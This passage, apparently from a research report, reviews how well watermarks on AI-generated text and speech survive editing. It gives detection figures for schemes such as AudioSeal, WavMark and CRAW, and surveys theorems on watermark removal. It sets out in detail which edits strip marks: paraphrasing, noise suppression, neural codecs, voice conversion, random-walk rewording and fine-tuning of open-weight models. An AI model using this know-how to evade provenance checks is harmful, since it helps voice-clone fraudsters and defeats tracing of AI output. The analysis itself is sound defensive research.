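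Other changes can mislead a detector in the same way. Gumma and colleagues mixed unmarked sentences into marked documents and found that the detection rate for a scheme called SimMark rose to almost 100% when 80% of the document was unmarked, even though the mixing should make detection harder. SimMark scores pairs of neighbouring sentences. The added sentences created more pairs, which can raise the score even if those pairs carry no mark. Te Lintelo and colleagues found that the way a model generates text also matters. When OLMoE always chose the most likely word, WoE detected 88.4% of the marked texts but also flagged up to 5.5% of unmarked texts generated the same way, well above the 1% target.

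Schäfer and colleagues found that the best-performing scheme on paraphrased text, at a false positive rate of 1%, depended on whether people or the same language model had written the unmarked texts.

Even a low detection rate can be useful if the false positive rate is much lower. Suppose a detector flags 10% of paraphrased watermarked texts and 1% of paraphrased unmarked ones. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the text came from the watermarked model by 10, while a negative result multiplies them by 0.91, which barely changes them. If the detector instead flags 5% of the paraphrased unmarked texts, a positive result only doubles the odds.

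## Testing whether a speech watermark survives compression, resynthesis and re-recording

Synthetic speech rarely reaches a detector unaltered. In the father's case, the caller's phone suppresses background noise and compresses the speech, the network drops the high frequencies, and the father might record the call by holding a second phone to the loudspeaker. The words and the voice survive these changes, but the watermark may not, because it is far fainter than the speech and the equipment isn't designed to preserve it.

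Three studies tested watermarks against many such changes. *AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre Watermarking on 20,000 clips from each of two speech collections, using 12 ordinary edits and three deliberate attacks. *SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) reproduced nine schemes and applied 22 kinds of change in 109 versions. It measured the share of message bits the detector recovered, which is about 50% when the mark is gone. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) tested five schemes on 200 five-second clips of studio-quality speech. None of the three tested SynthID, the mark that Google, OpenAI and ElevenLabs use.

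The results depend partly on how each study set its detection thresholds. Liu, Guo and colleagues fixed each threshold on unaltered recordings, as a company running a detector would. O'Reilly and colleagues chose a new threshold for every kind of change, using unmarked clips that had gone through the same change. Their method shows whether any evidence of the mark is left, but a company running a detector doesn't know how a recording has been changed and may miss that evidence. With light white noise, for example, O'Reilly and colleagues detected AudioSeal's mark in 100% of clips at a false positive rate of 1%. Brulec and colleagues, who kept AudioSeal's own threshold, detected it in 52% of their clips at the same noise level, with no false positives.

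The table gives detection rates from O'Reilly and colleagues at a 1% false positive rate. MaskMark rescales parts of the spectrogram, and Collaborative Watermark is a vocoder that marks the speech it produces.

| Change | AudioSeal | WavMark | Timbre | MaskMark | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Loss of frequencies above 4,000 Hz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
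| Light white noise | 100% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Simulated room echo | 96% | 98% | 100% | 93% | 83% |
| Speed changed by up to 5% | 15% | 0% | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| Light noise, then noise suppression | 4% | 0% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| EnCodec, a general neural codec | 100% | 0% | 68% | 15% | 26% |
| FACodec, a neural codec for speech | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 44% |

### Compression and telephone bandwidth

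MP3 compression stores barely audible sounds imprecisely, but most watermarks survive moderate compression. Very strong compression is harder to survive. Chernin and Fetaya compressed speech to 8 kilobits per second, far below the usual rate for music, and report F1 scores of 0.86 for AudioSeal, 0.89 for Timbre Watermarking and 0 for WavMark. F1 combines missed marks and false alarms into one score, and its maximum is 0.995 in a balanced test with a false positive rate of 1%.

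Studies disagree on whether watermarks survive Opus, a codec common in internet calls. O'Reilly and colleagues detected four of the five marks in every clip after Opus compression. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that detectors missed most marks after Opus compression, even though the speech still sounded good. Their fixed thresholds may explain part of the difference, and they also tested stronger compression.

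AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre Watermarking all kept F1 scores above 0.99 when Chernin and Fetaya reduced recordings to the telephone rate of 8,000 samples a second, which removes everything above 4,000 Hz, and then restored the original rate. Evidently, enough of each watermark to detect it lies at lower frequencies, where the voice is loud enough to hide it. Collaborative Watermark's detection rate was 0% after a similar filter, which suggests that its detector relies on higher frequencies. Wen and colleagues found the same weakness in several older schemes, which survived the loss of low frequencies much better than the loss of high ones.

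So narrow bandwidth alone needn't stop the father from detecting a mark. But a real call also removes the lowest frequencies, compresses the speech with a codec, and sometimes loses a fraction of a second of speech. These experiments applied such changes one at a time and didn't use a telephone connection.

### Background noise

Speech has about 480 times the energy of AudioSeal's mark, based on the signal-to-noise ratio Wu and colleagues measured. Noise with a hundredth of the speech's energy therefore has nearly five times the mark's energy. The detector can still find the mark because random noise tends to cancel out over thousands of samples. O'Reilly and colleagues detected the mark in 85% of clips even when the noise was as strong as the voice.

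WavMark is much more sensitive to white noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies. But *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) reports a 98% detection rate for WavMark when recorded background noise was added instead. Such noise is usually strongest at low frequencies, so it may leave much of WavMark's pattern unmasked. The test also made detection easier by giving the detector the starting point of each message.

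Noise can cause false alarms too. Brulec and colleagues set the threshold for DeltaMark, their codec-based scheme, to give a false positive rate of about 1% across a mix of conditions. With white noise, the detector found 99.7% of the marked clips but also flagged 15.1% of the unmarked ones. The false positive rate stayed below 4% in most of their other tests, so a company that calibrated this detector on clean speech could wrongly flag many unmarked recordings from a noisy street.

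A watermark's survival can also depend on the speaker's sex and language. Liu, Guo and colleagues balanced one of their collections by sex, age and language, and found that white noise destroyed marks in women's voices more often than in men's for all the schemes they tested. After EnCodec compression, AudioSeal's detector also wrongly flagged unmarked recordings of women more often than those of men. They found no consistent difference between age groups. The effect of language varied by scheme. For example, marks in Esperanto speech survived relatively well with AudioSeal but badly with WavMark.

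### Cropping and changes of speed

Cropping leaves the mark intact in the remaining sound, so survival depends on how much sound the detector needs. Timbre Watermarking repeats its whole message at every moment, and Wen and colleagues recovered nearly all its bits until they had cut away 90% of the recording. WavMark needs a full second for one message, and its F1 score fell below 0.05 when Chernin and Fetaya removed 95% of the recording, which leaves half a second of a ten-second clip.

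Changing a recording's speed shifts a watermark in both frequency and time. Playing the recording 5% faster moves a component at 1,000 Hz to 1,050 Hz, raises the voice by nearly a semitone and brings everything closer together in time. A detector that checks for the pattern at fixed frequencies and intervals will then check the wrong ones. Software can also stretch or shorten speech without changing its pitch, which disturbs only the timing. Timbre Watermarking survives stretching because its message doesn't change over time. O'Reilly and colleagues still detected it in every stretched clip, but in only 27% of clips after a change of speed, which also moves its frequencies.

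Wen and colleagues recovered fewer than 60% of the message bits from each of the nine schemes after small pitch changes that left the speech sounding good. They conclude that all watermarks have this weakness, but they didn't test MaskMark, which O'Reilly and colleagues detected in every clip after changes of speed or pitch. A designer can therefore overcome the problem. NeuMark, which marks speech inside a codec, also does better than most. Wu and colleagues recovered 82% of its bits after speed changes of up to 20%, compared with 49% to 62% for five earlier schemes.

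### From a loudspeaker to a microphone

When a loudspeaker plays a marked recording, the sound reaches a microphone both directly and after bouncing off the walls, floor and ceiling. The reflections arrive later and overlap with the next sounds, which smears the watermark's pattern in time. The loudspeaker and microphone strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and the room adds its own noise. Distance makes all this worse, because at 5 metres the direct sound has a hundredth of the energy it had at half a metre, while the reflections and room noise are about as strong as before.

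Wen and colleagues tested re-recording with five marked clips for each of their nine schemes. They played the clips through a MacBook Pro's built-in speaker and recorded them with a MacBook Pro's built-in microphone at 0.5, 2.5 and 5 metres. At 0.5 metres they also tried a HyperX USB microphone and a Logitech external speaker. They don't describe the room, though its size and furnishings would affect the echoes.

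At half a metre, WavMark and Timbre Watermarking kept more than 80% of their message bits, Wen and colleagues' threshold for survival. Most of the other schemes dropped to about 50%. Their summary table lists Patchwork, an older scheme, as surviving at this distance, but their text does not. At 2.5 metres only Timbre Watermarking was still above 80%, and at 5 metres no scheme was.

Four of the schemes also report whether a mark is present, separately from the message. WavMark's detector found the mark every time at half a metre, with all three combinations of equipment, and never at the longer distances. AudioSeal's result was 0.07% at half a metre and 4.36% at 5 metres. A real signal shouldn't get stronger with distance, so this was probably noise in the detector's output. SilentCipher ranged from 0% to 30% depending on the equipment and distance, and audiowmark stayed at 0%.

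With only five clips, a detector that finds the mark in all of them could still have a true detection rate as low as about 50% under those conditions. Wen and colleagues conclude that the choice of device matters little, but add that most schemes had already failed with the laptop alone, so a worse device could hardly reduce detection further.

Detecting a watermark after simulated "reverberation" doesn't show that it would survive being played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded in a real room. O'Reilly and colleagues detected AudioSeal in 96% of clips after adding the echo of real rooms by computer, and Juvela detected it in 82%. The simulation left out the loudspeaker, the room noise and the drop in volume, and both studies set the detection threshold after adding the echo.

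Designers can build a watermark to withstand being played aloud and re-recorded. Tai and Mansour's *Audio Watermarking over the Air With Modulated Self-Correlation* (2019) describes a watermark designed for one device to play and another to detect. The software repeats a pattern, and the detector compares the recording with a delayed copy of itself. The room's echoes distort both repeats in similar ways, so they still match. A more recent scheme, DeAR, was trained with simulated re-recording, but Wen and colleagues did not include it in their experiments, so their results cover only schemes that were not designed to survive re-recording.

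If the father holds a second phone a few centimetres from the first, the distance is more favourable than any in the experiment, but the watermark would still have to survive the call.

### Noise suppression in calls

Noise suppression software is designed to keep only the voice in a recording, so it can remove a faint watermark that doesn't sound like speech. Newer programs use neural networks that partly rebuild the voice, so they can remove a watermark even where it overlaps with speech.

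In the tests by O'Reilly and colleagues, noise suppression cut the detection rate to 4% or less for all five schemes. They added noise to the recordings first, but the noise alone can't explain the result, because with light noise and no suppression they detected AudioSeal, Timbre Watermarking and MaskMark in every clip.

Chernin and Fetaya used two other noise-suppression programs and found more variation. At the higher of two noise levels, F1 was between 0.03 and 0.12 for AudioSeal and Timbre Watermarking, but above 0.6 for AWARE, a scheme from 2025. Both studies used noisier audio than a quiet call and programs that process finished recordings. A phone has to process speech as it arrives and may change it less. The results show that noise suppression can erase a mark, but not how often it does so in ordinary calls.

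### Neural codecs

At 24,000 samples a second and 16 bits a sample, uncompressed speech takes 384,000 bits a second. Mimi, a recent neural codec for speech, uses about 1,100. Its decoder, trained on speech, fills in the missing details with plausible ones. Any watermark in the details the encoder left out is lost, and the replacements sound just as natural.

O'Reilly and colleagues found that detection generally fell as codecs used fewer bits, even though the speech still sounded good. AudioSeal, which was trained with EnCodec, survived it at a high bitrate, but its detection rate was 1% or less on the four codecs with the lowest bitrates. Detection at these bitrates was near zero for four of the schemes, although the paper's conclusion says this of every scheme. Collaborative Watermark kept rates of 37% to 44% on three of the four codecs, which is still too low to rely on.

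Rounding explains only part of the loss. Brulec and colleagues made random changes to EnCodec's latent numbers for speech, then re-encoded the speech. Only 31% of a change survived without rounding, compared with 24% with rounding at 24 kilobits per second and 16% at 6. The encoder and decoder have learned to preserve differences that affect how speech sounds, and they lose most others.

Codecs work against inaudible marks, but not against every mark that listeners fail to notice. O'Reilly and colleagues call current marks "shallow" because they don't change pitch, pronunciation or timing. DuraMark, one attempt at a deeper mark, adjusts syllable lengths, and a listener who has never heard the original can't tell that a syllable is slightly longer than it would have been.

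### Voice conversion

Voice conversion software extracts the words and some of the intonation from a recording, then generates new speech in a target speaker's voice. This replaces the original voice, which codecs are designed to preserve, and removes any watermark that depends on that voice.

Wen and colleagues put watermarked speech through five conversion systems and recovered about 50% of the message bits, no better than guessing, for every scheme they tested. They got the same result with a text-to-speech system that imitated a voice from a watermarked sample.

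Timbre Watermarking was the exception when the text-to-speech system had trained on marked recordings. The system learned the mark as part of the voice, and nearly 100% of the bits survived in new sentences, which matches the designers' own tests. But many current generators can imitate a voice from a short sample without training, and such a generator would probably lose a mark on the daughter's videos.

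### Training against codec damage

Several groups tried to repair the weakness to codecs in 2026. CRAW, by Chernin and Fetaya, starts from Timbre Watermarking and adds four changes. They tested each addition on 200 clips, which makes it possible to see what each one gains and costs. The first three columns of results are F1 scores, and the last is PESQ, the predicted sound quality:

| Version | EnCodec | TiCodec | Hardest noise suppression | PESQ |
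|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timbre Watermarking | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 4.02 |
| + training on codec and other damage | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 3.06 |
| + selective reading | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 3.58 |
| + masking | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 4.09 |
| + error correction | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 4.01 |

Nearly all the robustness comes from the training. Chernin and Fetaya damaged the marked speech with FACodec, noise, filters and simulated noise suppression. Listeners are more likely to hear a mark in the places where it survives such damage, and PESQ, a measure of speech quality, fell by almost a full point.

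The other three changes recover the quality:

1. Instead of averaging all moments of a recording equally, CRAW's detector learns which ones to rely on, so the embedding network can go easier on the rest.
2. After marking a recording, the software calculates which parts of the spectrogram lower PESQ the most and restores the original sound in the worst 10%.
3. The software repeats each of the ten message bits three times before marking, and the decoder can correct an error if the other two copies are right. If codec damage flips 10% of the bits at random, a majority vote gets only 2.8% wrong.

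The last step matters most for TiCodec. If the false positive rate stayed at 1%, an F1 of 0.68 would correspond to a detection rate of about 52%, and an F1 of 0.84 to about 73%.

PESQ probably overstates the quality of the final version, because the masking step chooses what to restore by its effect on PESQ. The other measures recovered less. The signal-to-noise ratio was 18 decibels and predicted intelligibility was 0.966, compared with 28 decibels and 0.993 for Timbre Watermarking. Chernin and Fetaya published samples but no listening test. Masking also raises the average time to mark a clip from 21 to 171 milliseconds, which matters little for a finished recording but could be a nuisance in a live conversation.

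The CRAW paper's comparison with rival schemes is also somewhat unfair to AudioSeal. CRAW does perform better, but by less than the F1 scores suggest. On 2,620 clips compressed with EnCodec at 6 kilobits per second, CRAW had an F1 score of 0.99 and AudioSeal 0.15, which for AudioSeal is equivalent to a detection rate of about 8%. The comparison judged every scheme by its message bits, but AudioSeal also has a separate output for the presence of the mark. Using that output at the same bitrate, Juvela detected 63% of marked clips, and Brulec and colleagues detected about 60%, though with a false positive rate of 3%.

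### Codecs that were not in the training

A designer can train a mark on today's codecs, but the people handling the speech may use others. Juvela examined this directly by training seven copies of one watermarking model, six of them with different codecs in the distortion layer and one with none. The model uses the decoder of a codec called DAC to add the mark and carries no message. The table gives detection rates for four of the copies, and for AudioSeal, on 1,000 clips at a false positive rate of 1%:

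| Tested on | Trained on EnCodec | Trained on Mimi | Trained on SNAC | Trained on Mimi and SNAC | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 21% | 92% | 89% | 97% | 100% |
| EnCodec, 6 kilobits per second | 100% | 98% | 89% | 98% | 63% |
| DAC | 7% | 96% | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2% | 28% | 57% | 63% | 2% |
| Mimi | 1% | 97% | 45% | 84% | 1% |
| SNAC | 1% | 2% | 97% | 80% | 1% |
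| NanoCodec | 2% | 74% | 71% | 77% | 1% |
| Simulated room echo | 3% | 8% | 5% | 25% | 82% |
| Three codecs in a row | 5% | 16% | 24% | 22% | 2% |

Marks from the copy trained on EnCodec survived EnCodec and almost nothing else. That copy even missed most marks in unaltered speech, presumably because every training clip had passed through the codec. Mimi and SNAC use far fewer bits than EnCodec, so a mark that survives them must be in parts of the signal that other codecs also tend to keep. Training on Mimi and SNAC together gave the best results overall, and 26 listeners rated the marked speech about as good as the originals.

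Even that copy detected only 63% of the marks after SpeechTokenizer and 25% after simulated room echo, where AudioSeal did much better. Repeated compression reduced detection further. The average detection rate was about 87% after one of the codecs from which Juvela drew the sequences, 51% after two and 22% after three. If each codec had removed marks independently, about 75% would have survived two. A voice message that passes through several apps could therefore lose a mark that would survive any one of them.

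Schemes that put the mark inside a codec show a similar pattern. Brulec and colleagues passed speech through EnCodec four times and detected DeltaMark in 89% of clips, compared with 11% for AudioSeal. A version of DeltaMark trained without codec damage reached 87%, so the location of the mark seems to matter more here than training on codec damage. DeltaMark's robustness also carried over to DAC, where the detection rate was at least 96.5%, but not to TiCodec, where it was 6.9%.

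NeuMark also survives EnCodec and DAC, but Wu and colleagues found it no better than guessing on WavTokenizer. That codec describes each moment of speech with a single choice from a list, instead of refining the description in several stages. NeuMark spreads its message across eight stages, so it has no other stages to rely on when a codec uses only one. Testing their own scheme, Hu and colleagues recovered as much as 97% of the message bits after EnCodec, but only about 50%, no better than guessing, when they first reduced the sampling rate to 16,000 samples a second.

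CRAW did much better than DeltaMark on TiCodec, with an F1 of 0.83 in the main test, which corresponds to a detection rate of about 71%. Neither scheme was trained on TiCodec. CRAW was trained on FACodec, another low-bitrate speech codec, while DeltaMark was trained on EnCodec with the rounding left out. This fits Juvela's finding that the choice of training codec matters more than whether one is used at all. But Chernin and Fetaya did not test CRAW on Mimi, SNAC or WavTokenizer, so its limits are less clear than those of the other schemes.

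Two other schemes are meant to make the mark resemble something a codec will keep. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) presents a mark that resembles speech and is present only while somebody is talking. Its designers report that it survives both familiar and unfamiliar reconstruction systems better than earlier schemes do. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) describes Redwing, which marks a speech generator's codec tokens as the generator produces them. Redwing relies on other codecs mostly replacing a token with a close neighbour, and spreads the mark so that such replacements do little harm. It works best on low-bitrate codecs. For codecs that leave the waveform nearly intact, its designers recommend marking the finished recording instead.

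A provider that learns of a new codec can train a better watermark for future speech, but it can't improve the marks in recordings already in circulation. Wen and colleagues consider this a basic weakness of audio watermarks. If a clip generated in 2026 is compressed with a 2030 codec, its only watermark will be the one from 2026.

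## What has been proved about removing watermarks

A theorem can cover every watermark, or every possible edit up to some limit, whereas tests cover only the edits, codecs and paraphrasers that somebody tried. But a theorem holds only under its assumptions. The theorems on removal seem to reach opposite conclusions, and most of the disagreement is about whether their assumptions hold.

### A limit on every detector

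Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that depends on the total variation distance (TV) between two sources of text, such as a language model and human writers. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the two sources' probabilities of producing a text in the set. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

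The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The detection rate can therefore exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, and it can't exceed 100%. Averaging this ceiling over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives a limit on the AUROC, another name for the AUC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the model's texts and human texts is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. At a false positive rate of 1%, no detector could find more than 21% of the model's texts. Finding 90% would require a TV of at least 0.89.

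Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as models get better at imitating people. They compared web text with text from four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that TV fell as the model grew. But to make the calculation possible, they had to sort all tokens into five groups, which hides differences, so the true values could be much larger.

The limit is a serious problem for classifiers because they rely on natural differences between human and machine text, whereas a watermark deliberately adds a difference. If marked 200-token press releases average 130 green tokens and unmarked ones average 100, TV is about 0.97 or more, and the limit on the AUROC is above 0.999. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that their limit can be close to 1 for a watermarked model.

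For watermarks, the theorem matters mainly after the text has been paraphrased. Suppose a program and a group of people each reword the same watermarked text. The detector's flag rate for the program's versions can exceed its rate for the people's versions by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of versions. If the program rewords text much as people do, this distance is small, so either the program removes the watermark or the detector also flags the people's versions.

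### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that small differences between human and machine text add up when a detector has several texts from one source. They proved that the number of independent texts needed for a given AUROC grows as 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, so halving the distance quadruples the number.

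Suppose 55% of a bot's posts have some feature that 45% of human posts have, and the posts don't otherwise differ, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.1. At a false positive rate of 1%, no detector could identify more than 11% of such bots from one post each. Counting the feature would identify about 38% of them from 100 posts each, and about 95% from 400. In an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, an ordinary classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it was given two passages instead of one.

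Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in a document aren't independent, and that a teacher can't ask a student for several essays to check one. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a second theorem for dependent texts, but it requires more texts. Pooling texts also helps detect a watermark only if some of the mark survives. If paraphrasing removes it completely, adding more texts doesn't help. But if paraphrasing leaves each of a press officer's releases with an average *z* of 0.5, the combined *z* for fifty releases averages about 3.5, which is strong evidence of a watermark.

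### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark "strong" if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. A "weak" one resists only a specified set of changes. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible, even with a secret key, if the remover can do two things:

- judge whether a response to a prompt is as good as the original
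- make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality and can lead, step by step, from any good response to any other

The remover keeps making changes and rejects those that lower the quality. This is a random walk among the good responses, and after enough steps the final text no longer depends on the original. Neither the changes nor the quality judgments depend on the key, so the final text doesn't either, and the detector flags it only as often as it flags unmarked text. At a false positive rate of 1%, removal succeeds 99% of the time. The main theorem guarantees only about half that success rate, because it makes no assumption about walks that start from texts of below-median quality.

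The final text must be as good as the original, but it can have a different meaning. A student can use any essay that would get the same grade. A press officer has less freedom, because the release must still say that the company will not close the Leeds plant. The judge can enforce this requirement, but then fewer texts are acceptable.

The attack moves from one good answer to another, so it can't work on a prompt that has only one. Zhang and colleagues argue that such an answer can't carry a watermark either. A watermark needs a prompt with many good answers, of which the key marks a small share, and the remover is trying to reach one of the unmarked ones.

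The theorem gives no figure for how many steps are enough. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on 200-token news texts from Llama 2 7B, random walks lowered the average *z* from 6.24 to 1.63 for the green list and from 8.21 to 1.46 for Unigram. GPT-4 preferred the originals only slightly. Unmarked text would average 0, however, so some of the watermark remained. At a false positive rate of 5%, where the threshold is 1.645, the detector would probably still have flagged nearly half the green-list texts. Zhang and colleagues expected longer walks to remove more.

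### Do the assumptions hold?

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on text. They took two answers to the same prompt, changed one up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which answer the result came from. The models identified the right one in all 4,555 tests, so the walks were still far from independent of their starting points.

Some good texts may also be impossible to reach from others by small edits without passing through bad ones. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* in small steps would probably produce incoherent mixtures of the two along the way, which a strict judge would reject.

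These results weaken the theorem's guarantee, but they don't show that the marks survived. Independence from the original text is enough to remove a mark, but it isn't necessary. For example, a reworded press release can be about the same plant as the original and contain no trace of the watermark.

The second part of the study measured removal directly. The best automatic judge of quality agreed only moderately with people (an F1 score of 77%). Walks guided by a judge that needed less computation removed 26% of the watermarks on average. That figure fell to about 10% when Harel-Canada and colleagues excluded texts that human reviewers considered worse than the originals.

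Those averages cover 21 combinations of watermark and type of change, several of which almost never removed the mark. A remover would choose the most effective one. Rewording one sentence at a time removed SIR's mark from about 49% of texts even after the correction for quality, though people had reviewed only 20 of the texts. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better judges could make such attacks practical, and language models have improved considerably since their study.

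In the SemField tests, the model that did the full rewrites was far larger than the marked models and could have written something at least as good without them, so those rewrites don't show whether a remover with a weaker model can succeed. Zhang and colleagues' theorem also covers that case. In their experiment, GPT-4 always ranked the marked model's text above text that the weaker model had written alone.

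For computer code, *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that no general judge of quality can exist, because no program can determine for every other program whether it does what the prompt asked. Someone removing a watermark may not need such a judge, though, because some edits, such as renaming a variable consistently, normally leave a program's behaviour unchanged. The same paper argues that obfuscation of this general kind breaks a common type of code watermark.

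Zhang and colleagues expect their argument to extend to sound, but they tested only text and images. The second assumption seems easier to meet for speech, because an enormous number of waveforms for the same sentence sound equally good. A low-bitrate neural codec already replaces nearly every sample in one step and removes most of the marks tested so far. Removing a mark in the rhythm would require audible changes, but many other rhythms would sound just as natural.

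The judge is harder to build because it has to check the words, the sound quality and the voice, and a scorer such as PESQ measures only sound quality. To deceive the father, the resulting audio has to sound like his daughter to him, which may be easier to achieve on a bad phone line than in a studio recording. Without an experiment on speech, nobody knows how long such a walk would take.

### Guarantees against limited editing

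Some watermarks provably survive if the editor may change only part of a text. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee for Unigram holds because replacing a token can change only that token's colour. For example, if a 200-token text has 130 green tokens, at least 117 are still green after any 13 replacements. The *z* score is then at least 2.40, so a detector with a threshold of 2.33, for a false positive rate of 1%, still finds the watermark. An editor who knew the green list could evade detection with 14 replacements.

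An editor who doesn't know the list will replace some red words too, and about half the new words will be green. Each replacement therefore removes only 0.15 green tokens on average, so lowering the expected score to the threshold takes about 90 replacements. The guarantee covers the worst case, which matters for Unigram because outsiders can learn its list.

The speech watermarks in the earlier tests have no comparable guarantee. Most of their detectors are trained networks, and it is hard to calculate the largest effect a small change could have on one.

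### Undetectable watermarks

In 2023 Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir introduced watermarks that are provably undetectable, meaning that without the key, no program with realistic computing power can distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one, however many prompts it sends. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. Undetectability is a stricter condition than being distortion-free, because a distortion-free watermark can still favor certain outputs under a given key, and repeated prompts can reveal that bias.

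The scheme uses ordinary random numbers to generate the opening of each response, until the opening has enough entropy to be practically unique. It then computes the numbers for the rest of the response from the key and the opening. Because openings almost never repeat, the keyed numbers almost never do either, so an outsider has no consistent preference to measure.

An undetectable watermark can still be removed. In the simplest version of this scheme, changing one word in the opening gives the detector the wrong numbers for everything after it. More generally, undetectability limits what an outsider can learn about the mark, but someone who rewords every sentence may destroy the mark without knowing it was there. Undetectability does prevent an editor without the key from picking out the words that carry the most evidence.

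Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, combined undetectability with resistance to editing. Their codes produce strings of bits that look random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recognise them even after some bits have changed. A provider can use these bits in place of the random numbers that select the words.

As a simplified example, suppose the key divides 1,200 bits into 400 secret groups of three, and the watermark gives each group an even number of 1s. In a random string, about 200 groups would have an even number, with a standard deviation of 10. If an editor flips 10% of the bits in a marked string, about 302 groups still have an even number. If the editor flips 20%, about 243 do, which is more than four standard deviations above chance.

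Groups of three bits would be too easy to discover from a large amount of output, so a secure code needs larger groups, which are more fragile. With ten bits in each group, flipping 10% of the bits leaves only 55% of the groups with an even number of 1s.

Later work extends the theory. *New constructions of pseudorandom codes* (2024) focuses on codes that carry no message and only need to be distinguishable from other strings after damage. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) uses a definition of robustness that covers even changes chosen by someone who knows the key.

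All such guarantees hold only up to some level of damage, and predictable text uses up part of that allowance. "Mathematica" follows "Principia" whatever bit the watermark has to encode next, so a forced word can act as an error before anyone edits the text. Practical schemes also lag behind the theory. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents a practical scheme that performs well in robustness tests, but the paper proves undetectability only for a separate, theoretical scheme.

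### Marks in open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with software that leaves out the watermarking step. For the output to be watermarked even then, the maker has to change the model's weights. One way is to train the model on watermarked text until it reproduces the pattern.

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, change the model's parameters directly. In some models, each token has a bias, a fixed number that the last layer adds to the token's score. The maker changes every bias by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of ε (epsilon), and keeps the list of amounts as the key. If "grey" gets 0.5, its weight is multiplied by 1.65 in every sentence. The result resembles Unigram, except that tokens are green or red to varying degrees. The detector adds up the amounts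 for all the distinct tokens in a text.

Christ and colleagues proved that someone who doesn't know the model's original biases can't remove this mark without ruining the model. A model with a vocabulary of *n* tokens has *n* biases, which define a point in *n*-dimensional space. The remover has the marked point but doesn't know the direction back to the original. With so many dimensions, a step in a random direction makes almost no progress in the right one, so the remover has to move so far to undo the mark that the model writes badly. Ignoring constants, that distance is about √(*n*/log *n*) times the size of the mark, or roughly 60 times for a vocabulary of 50,000.

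The proof assumes that, as far as the remover knows, the original biases follow a bell curve centred on the marked ones. The maker must therefore know something the remover doesn't. Christ and colleagues think some such assumption is necessary, because a remover who knew enough about good text could train a new model. For detection from text, they also assume that the remover changes only the biases.

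In experiments with OPT-6.7B, researchers tried to remove the mark by adding more random noise. When the noise was as strong as the mark, the detection rate stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more. With noise twice as strong and an ε of 1, the detector still found at least half the marks, but the quality score fell to 0 out of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text.

Random noise is a weak test because the theorem shows that this sort of change is inefficient. Also, at an ε of 0.3, the guarantee is meaningful only for texts with at least 125 distinct tokens, and the vast majority of the responses in the experiment had fewer than 100.

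Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested watermarks embedded in model weights against changes that people routinely make to downloaded models: storing the weights less precisely to save memory (quantisation), deleting some of them (pruning), merging models, and training a model further on their own material (fine-tuning). Most of the watermarks survived some of these changes, but none survived them all.

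Gloaguen and colleagues also point out a more basic problem with the 2024 mark. No prominent open-weight model has biases in its last layer, so the maker has to add them, and a user can disable them. The remover knows that the original biases were all zero, so the assumption behind the proof fails.

Fine-tuning remains the main difficulty for newer marks, and a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could weaken the mark without intending to. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that its own mark was detected 70% of the time after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, at a false positive rate of 5%. The best rival results were 48% and 23%. In tests of Llama 2 7B, *OpenStamp* (2026) found that fine-tuning weakened every mark, including its own. Quantisation did less damage to the 2024 mark, which still scored about 0.99 afterwards. *OpenStamp* adds that a mark may stay strong in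 general text but weaken in answers to instructions, which are what most users want from a chatbot.

### What the theorems jointly allow

The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what an editor can do. If an editor can change only a limited share of a text, as when a press officer corrects a few phrases, a designer can guarantee that the watermark survives, provided the text is long enough and has enough entropy.

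No guarantee is possible against someone with an unmarked model as good as the marked one. That person can generate a new text with the unmarked model, and because the text has no connection with the key, the detector will flag it only at the false positive rate. The same applies to a caller with an equally good unmarked voice generator. Capable open-weight models without watermarks are already available, so this situation is common.

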